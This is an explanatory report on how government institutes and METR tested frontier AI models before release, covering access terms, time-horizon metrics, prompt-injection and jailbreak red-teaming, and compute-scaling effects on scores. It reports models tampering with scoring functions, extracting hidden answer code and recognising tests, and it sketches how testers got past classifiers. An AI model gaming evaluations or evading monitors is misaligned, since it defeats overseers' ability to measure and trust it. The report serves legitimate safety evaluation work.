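Anthropic gave the upgraded model the same name as its predecessor, so the institutes called them "Sonnet 3.5 (new)" and "Sonnet 3.5 (old)". A rule that required new tests only when a company announced a model under a new name would not have covered the upgrade. Anthropic released the upgrade with a public trial version of computer use, a feature that let the model look at screenshots, move the cursor, click and type.

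The institutes' published tests did not cover this feature. Their agents worked through text commands and could not control a screen or mouse. US AISI listed tools with graphical interfaces as a possible addition to later biology tests. UK AISI did not publish its biology work, so it may have tested the feature privately, but there is no public evidence that it did.

An agent with a command line can already do much of what a person does with a mouse, so the hacking and software scores would probably still have been useful. The safeguard tests had a more serious gap, because the user was the attacker in all of them. A model that operates someone's computer is also exposed to prompt injection from web pages, as ChatGPT's plugins had been in 2023, and testing Sonnet against jailbreaks could not show how well it would resist those attacks.

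### Effect on the releases

The institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their initial findings before the launches. There is no public evidence that either company delayed a release, changed a model or added a safeguard as a result. Anthropic released Sonnet even though both institutes had got past its safeguards. On most of the capability tests, both models performed similarly to models already on sale, so the results gave little reason for a delay.

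The institutes wrote that nobody should take their findings as a sign that either model was safe or appropriate for release. According to TIME, the British institute often does not disclose its results or whether companies have acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid while the system remained voluntary.

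## METR's tests of OpenAI models in 2025: what an outside evaluator is given, and for how long

METR, which was called ARC Evals when it examined GPT-4, tested several more OpenAI models before their release in 2025, including the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April, GPT-5 in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming jobs, in November. During that period, OpenAI began to show METR some of the models' reasoning and to answer written questions about how it had trained them. METR still had only two or three weeks for each test, and in November OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication.

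METR assessed the risk that GPT-5 or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max might speed up AI research more than tenfold, and the risk that either might acquire and keep the resources it needed to run without human control. The second risk is close to the autonomous replication that ARC Evals had looked for in GPT-4. METR also assessed whether GPT-5 could sabotage AI development or mislead researchers about its abilities. It left general sabotage out of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, partly because a convincing assessment might require much closer work with the developer.

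### Measuring ability by the length of a task

METR's main measure is the time horizon. METR defines it as the length of software task that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. "Length" means the time a skilled person needs, however long the model takes. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. People do the tasks, and METR records or estimates how long each one takes them.
2. The model attempts the same tasks as an agent.
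3. METR plots the model's success rate against the human working time and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve.
4. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50 percent.

In simplified form, a model's chance of success on a task is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a time horizon of two hours and k is 1.

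| Human working time | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This hypothetical model would fail one in five half-hour tasks, so a two-hour horizon does not mean anyone could safely give it two hours of work.

METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 170 tasks in programming, hacking, AI research and general reasoning. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The horizon for 80 percent success was about 30 minutes. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models similarly, so comparisons between models are more reliable than any single figure.

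### What OpenAI supplied

| | o3 and o4-mini | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of METR's report | 16 April 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 19 November 2025 |
| Testing period | 15 days | Three weeks | Two weeks |
| Version tested | Earlier checkpoints | The reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking | An early checkpoint, then the final one |
| What METR could read | Outputs | Outputs, and reasoning in some tests | Outputs, and reasoning in some tests |
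| Information from OpenAI | Some internal test results | Answers to a checklist | Answers to a checklist, other test scores |
| Time horizon | 1 h 30 min (o3), 1 h 15 min (o4-mini) | 2 h 15 min | 2 h 42 min |

The 15-day figure for o3 and o4-mini comes from OpenAI's system card. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* gives the period as three weeks. The two figures would agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

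Both models did better than METR's earlier trend had predicted. METR also caught o3 cheating, known as reward hacking, in about 1 percent of its attempts. One task was to make a calculation run faster on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 tampered with the scoring instead, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short time. METR scored these runs as zero.

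One of METR's two ways of finding reward hacking, described in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), was to look for suspiciously high scores and inspect those runs by hand. This method can't catch sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, because a sandbagging model gets low scores. METR saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs but did not think outputs alone would necessarily reveal it.

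For GPT-5, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning in some tests. METR used another model to search 789 runs for sandbagging and found no clear evidence of it. METR staff also read some of the reasoning and found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. In one run, it identified METR's exact task.

METR also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions that testing could not answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's answers included these assurances:

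- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities.
- It had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results.
- It knew of no tools or techniques that would drastically improve the model's performance.

METR said in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that these answers had made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. It concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI research tenfold, sabotage AI development or survive independently of people.

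METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes an unusually detailed log of the test:

- **4 November:** METR received an early checkpoint.
- **5 November:** It received access to that checkpoint's reasoning and sent OpenAI the checklist.
- **7 November:** It received another checkpoint, also with visible reasoning.
- **10 November:** OpenAI answered the most critical questions.
- **11 November:** METR learned that the checkpoint of 7 November was the final one.
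- **12 November:** METR learned that a bug might have affected its results and that it should ideally run the tests again.
- **14 November:** METR sent OpenAI a draft report.

METR collected its main results after the warning about the bug and only two days before it sent the draft. It could read the reasoning in only 81 runs, 11 of them from the early checkpoint. For those runs OpenAI did not offer "zero data retention", a setting under which a company keeps no record of what users send and receive. In 2023 the British government had obtained a promise that companies would not log its tests.

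METR judged the new model a low-risk improvement on GPT-5. It said it had not verified OpenAI's answers and had assumed they were true.

### How long the conclusion was meant to hold

METR pointed out that if it had found GPT-5 dangerous, the best time to act would already have passed, because the risks included internal use and theft of the model. METR therefore tried to reach conclusions that would also cover the next models.

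METR said its conclusions about GPT-5 would probably still hold after further progress no larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5. But someone has to test the next model to find out whether it is within that margin. METR acknowledged this circularity in November and switched to a fixed period of six months.

To estimate the worst case for that period, METR extrapolated from past growth in the time horizons of OpenAI's models. It assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model internally 60 days earlier, and took a figure near the top of the resulting range. This gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. To be cautious, METR then considered what a model with a 20-hour horizon could do.

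METR thought even that model would be unlikely to speed up AI research tenfold. Engineers would still have to check the model's code, and checking can take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. METR had also found that agents did worse in messy real situations than in its tests. Some agents that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine. In METR's early 2025 trial, AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower.

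An exceptional advance in algorithms or an especially large increase in computing power could make the forecast wrong. METR had in effect limited how long its finding applied and named the events that should prompt an earlier test, though nothing obliged OpenAI to arrange one. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its published model evaluations, and the next one of an OpenAI model is dated 26 June 2026, seven months later. METR had carried out a broader risk assessment exercise in February and March.

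### The dispute over shorter testing

In April 2025, shortly before the release of o3, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months to test GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that some testers now had less than a week, and quoted one of them as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

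The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises two further complaints from the sources. The first was that OpenAI had promised to fine-tune versions of its models to see whether they could help someone make a biological weapon, but had done so only with older, less capable models. The second was that it tested checkpoints and then kept developing them, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

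OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said it followed best practices on fine-tuning and documented them openly.

Comparing six months with a few days overstates the change. Most of GPT-4's outside experts each spent no more than a working week on the model, spread over those months, and automated tests can now run far more attempts in a day. METR also had 15 days with o3, which was more than some testers had. But automation helps least with new tests and with unexpected results, which people have to investigate.

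The complaint about fine-tuning is harder to dismiss, because METR itself said after testing GPT-5 that models closer to dangerous levels would need much more rigorous tests, perhaps with more fine-tuning. The bug in November showed that even the checkpoint OpenAI had declared final could have a fault that affected test results.

OpenAI published its system card for o3 on the day of release, so readers could see at once how long METR had to test the model and which checkpoints it had tested. Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 but did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until mid-April. METR reported in August that it had evaluated a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its list of published evaluations includes no Google model.

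### How typical these terms were

METR had more time than many outside testers. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, but that was about 15 working days, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 as appropriate for most model evaluations.

Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests but not design new ones, build a special scaffold or repeat tests that went wrong. METR managed to repeat its tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but not to fully compare its own scaffold with Codex, the software OpenAI had made for its programming models. In a partial comparison, the model did worse with Codex, reaching a time horizon of less than an hour.

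Charnock and colleagues also propose three levels of access. The lowest combines black-box access with minimal information about the model, and might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk. At the middle level, testers can, for example, fine-tune the model and learn how the company ran its own tests. At the highest level, they can also examine the model's inner workings. METR's access in 2025 was closest to the lowest level. It could read some of the models' reasoning, but Charnock and colleagues count that as part of black-box access. One example they give of minimal information is OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own.

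### Who decides what the public learns

A company that invites an outside test can choose the tester, set the deadline and decide what to disclose. Brundage and colleagues found that companies usually settle these terms in individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and that companies can substantially influence whether and when results are published.

METR published more about its terms than most outside evaluators. It tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the report only for confidential material. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result, and that it could freely publish anything based only on access that the public now also had. It also told readers not to rely on the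 evaluation as formal oversight.

The public version of the GPT-5 report had redactions too. METR's Lucas Sato listed them in an online comment: details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August, six days before release. He said none had affected the conclusions.

There is no evidence that OpenAI softened METR's findings, and the published reports include embarrassing ones, such as o3's cheating. The limits matter most where an argument depends on information readers can't see. METR chose its 60-day allowance for internal models before OpenAI told it anything on the subject. Confidential information from OpenAI then made METR more confident in the 20-hour ceiling, but outsiders can't check whether that information justified the added confidence.

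METR takes no payment for these evaluations, but it accepts access to models and free use of them from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for its evaluations, research and engineering, so it still depends on their goodwill. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. They would still let companies correct factual errors before publication.

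Companies have good reasons for some of the restrictions. Leaked details of how testers got round a model's safeguards could help attackers. A tester who works with several companies might unintentionally pass one company's methods to another. Longer tests also take up staff time and can delay a release. METR considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for trade secrets, and thinks confidentiality lets developers share technical details they would otherwise withhold. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could reduce the burden of testing by appointing one person to deal with testers and adopting standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate each test afresh.

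### Better access, less reliable scores

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol under the same confidentiality terms. OpenAI had given METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and instructions for using the Codex software. METR had better access than in 2025, but it could no longer get a reliable time horizon because the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating.

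| How METR treated cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 2 h 42 min | About 11 hours |
| As success | About 3 h 50 min | More than 270 hours |
| Left those attempts out | Not reported | 71 hours |

METR found 14 cases of cheating in 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Counting them as successes and removing seven faulty tasks raised the time horizon only to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which would not have changed METR's conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

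METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so it relied less on its own test than before and more on information from the company.

METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so obvious. OpenAI's monitoring had also caught misbehaviour during internal use, and the company had told METR about it. METR expected OpenAI to notice more serious problems as well. But it warned that a later model that seemed better behaved might simply have learned to avoid detection. METR said outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems to rule that out, which a conventional test before release does not provide.

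## ChatGPT agent in 2025: testing a product that gained a browser and a terminal

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could use websites, run programs and work through long tasks on a virtual computer. The British and American institutes both tested it, and OpenAI showed UK AISI far more about its safeguards than it had shown METR about its models that year. OpenAI has since withdrawn the product, and its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, directs users to a successor, ChatGPT Work. PPC Land reports that ChatGPT Work runs on GPT-5.6.

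### What the browser and terminal changed

ChatGPT agent combined two earlier OpenAI products: Operator, which could click and type on web pages, and deep research, which gathered material from many sources and wrote a report. It also had a terminal and could read from accounts the user connected, such as Gmail. When a website required a login, the user could take over the browser, sign in and hand back control. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that these tools and the larger number of users raised the product's overall risk.

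The main new danger was prompt injection, which had already exposed users' emails through ChatGPT's plugins in a 2023 demonstration. With ChatGPT agent, an attacker might steal private information and also trigger harmful actions on any website where the user was logged in.

Users could also misuse the agent by giving it long tasks that an ordinary chatbot would have handled only in pieces. Two virologists from SecureBio found that it could take on background research, experimental design and practical advice in a single request, which gave a malicious user a clearer path to causing harm.

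The underlying model was new but closely related to o3, and it did about as well as o3 on OpenAI's tests of hacking and AI research. OpenAI focused on hacking results with web browsing switched off, because the model could otherwise have looked up published solutions. That made the comparison with o3 fairer, but the test showed little about what an attacker could do with the browser.

OpenAI added several protections against prompt injection. The agent asked for confirmation before actions such as purchases, and paused on sensitive sites if the user stopped watching. OpenAI restricted the terminal's internet access and turned off ChatGPT's memory. It said it might later change the rule about watching and the limits on the terminal and memory. Any of these changes would be a good reason to repeat the tests.

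OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares how often the new model and two versions of Operator resisted attacks in the visual browser.

| Attack | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a web page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Attempts to extract information already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Attempts to make the agent fetch private information and pass it on | 58% | 75% | 67% |

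A third of the attacks in the last row succeeded against the new model, a larger share than against Operator with o3. These figures overstate the risk to users because they exclude the surrounding filters and confirmations. But the new model, which had more tools, was in some ways easier to manipulate than the one it replaced.

### The private testers

OpenAI hired several cybersecurity organisations to look for prompt injections that could steal data. It did not name the organisations or publish their findings, to avoid helping attackers. Most of the outside testing that OpenAI described in detail concerned biological weapons.

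SecureBio tested a helpful-only version of the agent. On ten questions that required an extensive search of the scientific literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. It performed about as well as o3 on tasks that did not depend on combining sources. The agent seemed to change during the testing. It began answering after a single short burst of reasoning instead of a long series of steps, and its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. SecureBio would have underestimated the agent if it had tested only after the change.

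Other testers attacked the safeguards. Sixteen people with doctorates relevant to biosafety sent OpenAI 179 submissions, 110 of which they considered unsafe. Sixteen of the submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and before launch the company either fixed each problem or decided its policy allowed the content. FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks and found three ways to get past some, but not all, layers of defence. It judged the agent more resistant than comparable models it had tested, but warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use.

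OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent helped people without biosafety training answer questions about making two biological agents. With it, average scores rose from 44.7 to 50.5 percent on one quiz and fell from 37.8 to 36.9 percent on the other. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, so the results could not rule out a modest benefit to an attacker.

Despite this result, OpenAI decided to apply the safeguards it reserved for models with "High" biological capability. It had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level, but reasoned that small improvements could add up to a dangerous one. A company could miss this if it compared each model only with the one before it.

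### UK AISI's repeated attacks on the biological safeguards

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The safeguards included two automated monitors outside the model. A fast filter identified conversations about biology and passed them to a second model, which assessed whether the answer was safe to show the user.

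OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) lists what the British testers received:

- prototypes of the safeguards before release
- helpful-only models
- OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse
- the second monitor's chain of thought
- the option of having individual protections switched off.

OpenAI also stopped its enforcement system from banning the testers' accounts. This help let the testers find weaknesses that would have been much harder for an ordinary attacker to find.

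UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and UK AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it reported that government testers had found seven universal attacks over four rounds. The early rounds used o3 and older safeguards, but the attacks also worked on early versions of the agent. By September, OpenAI had counted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from UK AISI. That count covers a longer period and may include less serious weaknesses.

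OpenAI had patched all seven attacks by the time it published the system card, but it was still planning to send the testers the updated system. The agent seems to have been released before they had tried the fully patched version. The later rounds gave UK AISI a chance to test it, but neither side published a list of the fixes it had checked.

OpenAI reported that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger than before. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded. UK AISI could not test whether this would happen because account bans were switched off. OpenAI tested it separately by sending two days of red-team conversations through its normal enforcement process, and its staff identified and banned every active tester.

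### CAISI's attack on the released product

CAISI looked at a different risk, that an outsider could take control of a user's agent. It received early access to learn how the product worked, then tested the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, they could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

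CAISI first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a prompt injection and got past those defences in about half of its attempts. Ordinary security testers might have dismissed the flaws as harmless, and a test of the model alone would not have found them. CAISI used ChatGPT agent to help look for the flaws.

OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of receiving the report. In its account, OpenAI does not mention CAISI testing the fix. The flaws were in a product already on sale, and OpenAI did not say how long they had been there or whether it had looked for signs that anyone else had exploited them.

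Nearly all these details come from OpenAI. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that the institute had received in-depth access, including to non-public tools. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed that the American institute took part in the work. Both statements referred readers to the companies for the findings.

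### Anthropic's work with the same institutes

Both institutes also tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. They attacked several versions before and after release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received models with no, partial and full protections, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and adapt it to harder ones. They could also use the classifiers' score for each attempt to judge whether they were getting closer to a successful attack.

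Anthropic's testers found ways to disguise harmful requests and to mislead the classifiers about whether someone had already reviewed the content. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards, because patching that attack alone would have left related weaknesses open. The testers had also recently used an automated system to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still using that jailbreak to improve its defences when it published its account. Anthropic did not report the number of attacks, their success rates or how long repairs took, so readers cannot tell from the two companies' accounts whose safeguards were stronger.

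### Why one round of testing is not enough

After a company fixes the weaknesses that testers found, someone has to test the new version to see whether the fixes work and whether a slightly different attack gets around them. Otherwise, outsiders have to rely on the company's own claims. This happened with a later fix to GPT-5.5's safeguards, which UK AISI could not verify.

The American institute had already shown that testing a model only against old attacks can be misleading. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes prompt-injection tests on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes' joint report on that model had not covered prompt injection. The upgraded model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the most effective known attack succeeded only 11 percent of the time. Red-teamers from the American and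 British institutes then designed new attacks for this model, using one set of tasks to develop them and another to test them. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time.

Giving the attacker more attempts also raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57 percent with one attempt to 80 percent with 25. An attacker who can place instructions on many web pages, or send many emails, may get that many attempts with little effort.

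In a later public competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against every model, according to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones too, but the reverse was not true. A tester could therefore start with attacks that had worked on a resistant model, but would still need to develop new ones for a model that resisted them.

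Testers will probably always find another attack, so it is more useful to measure how much harder each one is to find. UK AISI could judge this for OpenAI's biological safeguards because it had attacked them for months. But testers who work this closely with a company to improve its defences may find it harder to judge them independently. OpenAI released two products while the work was still going on, and as far as the public record shows, the repeated testing did not delay either launch.

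### The international exercise on testing agents

In July 2025 institutes and government bodies from eight countries, together with the European Commission, ran a joint exercise on how to test agents. It was their third, after exercises in November 2024 and February 2025. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the main aim was to improve testing methods, so the participants did not name the models.

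Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models, each acting as an agent with simulated tools, attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the user made an innocent request, but the agent then came across a malicious instruction in a file or on a website. A third group of tasks was innocent but ambiguous, such as sending a document to one of several people with the same name.

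The larger model passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23 percent. The best results in the earlier exercise with chat models had been around 99 percent. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, thought the gap might mean that agents are harder to make safe, but cautioned that the two exercises had used different models and tasks. The scoring made the agents look more dangerous than they were. An agent could fail an ambiguous task simply because it could not use the tools, and agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the innocent tasks in English. The French participants concluded that a single pass rate for such different situations was extremely difficult to interpret.

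Testers can often judge a chatbot by its answer, but they have to read an agent's whole record of reasoning and actions. Some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. Human reviewers failed these agents because they had already done part of the harm, while some of the AI models used as judges passed them. The two AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23 and 28 percent of cases, usually because they were more lenient. Companies and institutes that rely on AI judges to repeat agent tests cheaply could therefore miss unsafe behaviour.

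Britain led the part on hacking, which used two other models and 119 challenges from public collections. The testers changed one setting at a time. Removing either the command-line tools or the Python tool made no significant difference, probably because the two could do many of the same things. Doubling the amount of text the models could process per attempt hardly helped, though Seah and colleagues warned that it might help more capable models. Results varied a lot between identical attempts. On about half the challenges in the easier collection, the same model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

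Faults in the test environment, such as missing files, appeared in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. The challenges were still solvable, but the faults may have made the models look worse at hacking than they were.

In the fraud and leaks tests, weak ability could instead make an agent look safer. The Canadian team found that agents working in Farsi often started harmful tasks but completed only part of them because they had trouble with the tools. They finished more often in English. The team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable in the language.

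## The same model with more computing power and better tools: does an old test still hold?

A model can score higher on a safety test without any change to its weights if its user lets it work for longer, gives it more attempts or adds a tool that shows whether its answers are right. UK AISI measured some of these effects in 2026, and on certain kinds of task they were large enough to cast doubt on older test results.

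Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. Testers usually measure it in tokens, counting everything the model reads and writes during an attempt. They limit the tokens, steps, time or money each attempt can use, to keep tests affordable and comparable. Until late 2025, these limits seldom affected the results of hacking tests, because many agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from a mistake well before reaching them.

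### Longer runs

In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described an experiment with Irregular, a security testing company. Each organisation ran models released before and during November 2025 on part of its own private set of hacking tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. No model can take in that much text at once, so UK AISI's software condensed the history of each run as it grew, and Irregular did something similar.

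The newer models improved substantially with token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. Older models improved too, but by less. About 8 percent of UK AISI's tasks went unsolved in every attempt until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

In UK AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The institute gave the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That budget is 25 times larger, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds a little over 5 points. At the same pace, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

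The experiment covered only hacking and had too few runs to determine exact success rates. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to other subjects. It tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with the same scaffold and the same large budgets. The table shows how much the average score rose when models could exceed the budget that published tests typically allow.

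| Test | Typical budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (jobs at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
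| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the software tests were small partly because testers already use large budgets for them. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues also reused UK AISI's results for ten models on 71 hacking challenges, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens.

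Whether an old score still holds therefore depends partly on whether the model's score was still rising when the test stopped. METR (2026) considers a single score sufficient where extra spending hardly changes it, but wants a measure that accounts for spending where extra spending raises the score substantially.

A fixed token budget also affects long tasks more than short ones. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, agents use thousands of tokens on work that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. These horizons are for 80 percent success, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50 percent. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the set was 12 hours when AISI described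 the set earlier in the year.

Newer models generally gained more from a large computing budget than older ones did. A budget that was enough for one model may therefore be too small for the next, and comparing the two at the old limit will understate the progress between them.

### Feedback and tools

McFadyen and colleagues also ran a controlled test of one form of elicitation. Models could submit up to 999 answers in each attempt. In one version, the software only acknowledged each answer, while in the other it told the model whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, gave it a partial score. The model, scaffold and token limit were the same in both versions.

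On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised the success rate by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they raised it by 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. In the other three tests, feedback had no statistically clear effect on final success.

An agent attacking a computer network can often get this kind of feedback without a tester's help, because it can run an exploit and see the result. Someone asking for advice on a biology experiment would usually have to carry out the experiment to find out whether the advice was right. A new tool that checks the model's work could therefore matter more than one that gives it another way to do the work.

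However, McFadyen and colleagues scored generously, counting an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct. When they graded only the first or last answer in the version without feedback, success rates fell on most of the tests. A user who cannot tell the right answer from the wrong ones would benefit less than the main results suggest.

The study used one simple scaffold throughout, so it does not show how much a better scaffold would add. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with tools including a code browser and a debugger. In 2024 it became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. We cannot tell how much of that success came from the tools without a matched run of the same model in a plainer scaffold.

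### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model succeeds in 5 percent of its attempts at a task, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 64 percent. A test that allowed only one attempt would make the model look much less capable than it would be for someone who could run it 20 times.

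Real attempts are not fully independent. The model may misunderstand a task the same way every time or lack knowledge the task requires. A fault in the test environment can ruin every attempt. A success rate averaged over many tasks can also hide that the model often solves a few of them and never solves the rest. These hypothetical cases all start from a 5 percent success rate on the first attempt.

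| Where the 5 percent comes from | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| The model has an independent 5 percent chance each time, on every task | 64% |
| It solves one task in ten half the time, and never solves the others | 10% |
| It always solves one task in 20, and never solves the others | 5% |
| One of 20 equally likely methods works, and the model never repeats a method | 100% |

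If the model starts over on each attempt, uneven difficulty can only lower the 64 percent figure. An agent that keeps a record of its failures can exceed 64 percent, because each failure leaves fewer methods to try. On a live network, though, a failed attack may alert the defenders and make the next attempt harder.

The results from Humanity's Last Exam show how far off the simple formula can be. With 5 million tokens in total, the models solved 41.7 percent of the questions in one long attempt and 60.6 percent when McFadyen and colleagues divided the tokens among ten shorter ones. The larger budget had added only about 12 points on this test, so a single short attempt probably succeeded at least 30 percent of the time. If every question had a 30 percent chance of being solved on each attempt, ten independent attempts would have solved 97 percent of them. The models most likely fell short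 of that because some questions were too hard for them however often they tried.

Bradley Brown (2025), in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, found a similar pattern over a much wider range. The share of problems solved at least once often rose by a steady amount with each tenfold increase in attempts, up to a ten-thousandfold increase. If every problem had the same 5 percent chance of being solved on each attempt, the share would have passed 99 percent after 100 attempts and then almost stopped rising.

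Many short attempts also cannot always replace a long one. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long attempt that used the same total number of tokens. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues offer an explanation in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*: the number of tokens a model needs to solve a particular task varies fairly little from one success to another. If the limit per attempt is well below that number, nearly every attempt will run out of tokens before solving the task. A tester who reports that a model failed 20 times needs to say how long each attempt could last.

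### The same weights in two products

OpenAI also sells GPT-5.5 as GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model run with a setting that uses parallel test-time compute. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats safety results for the standard version as "strong proxies" for Pro, and reports separate tests of Pro where the company thought the setting could materially affect the risk.

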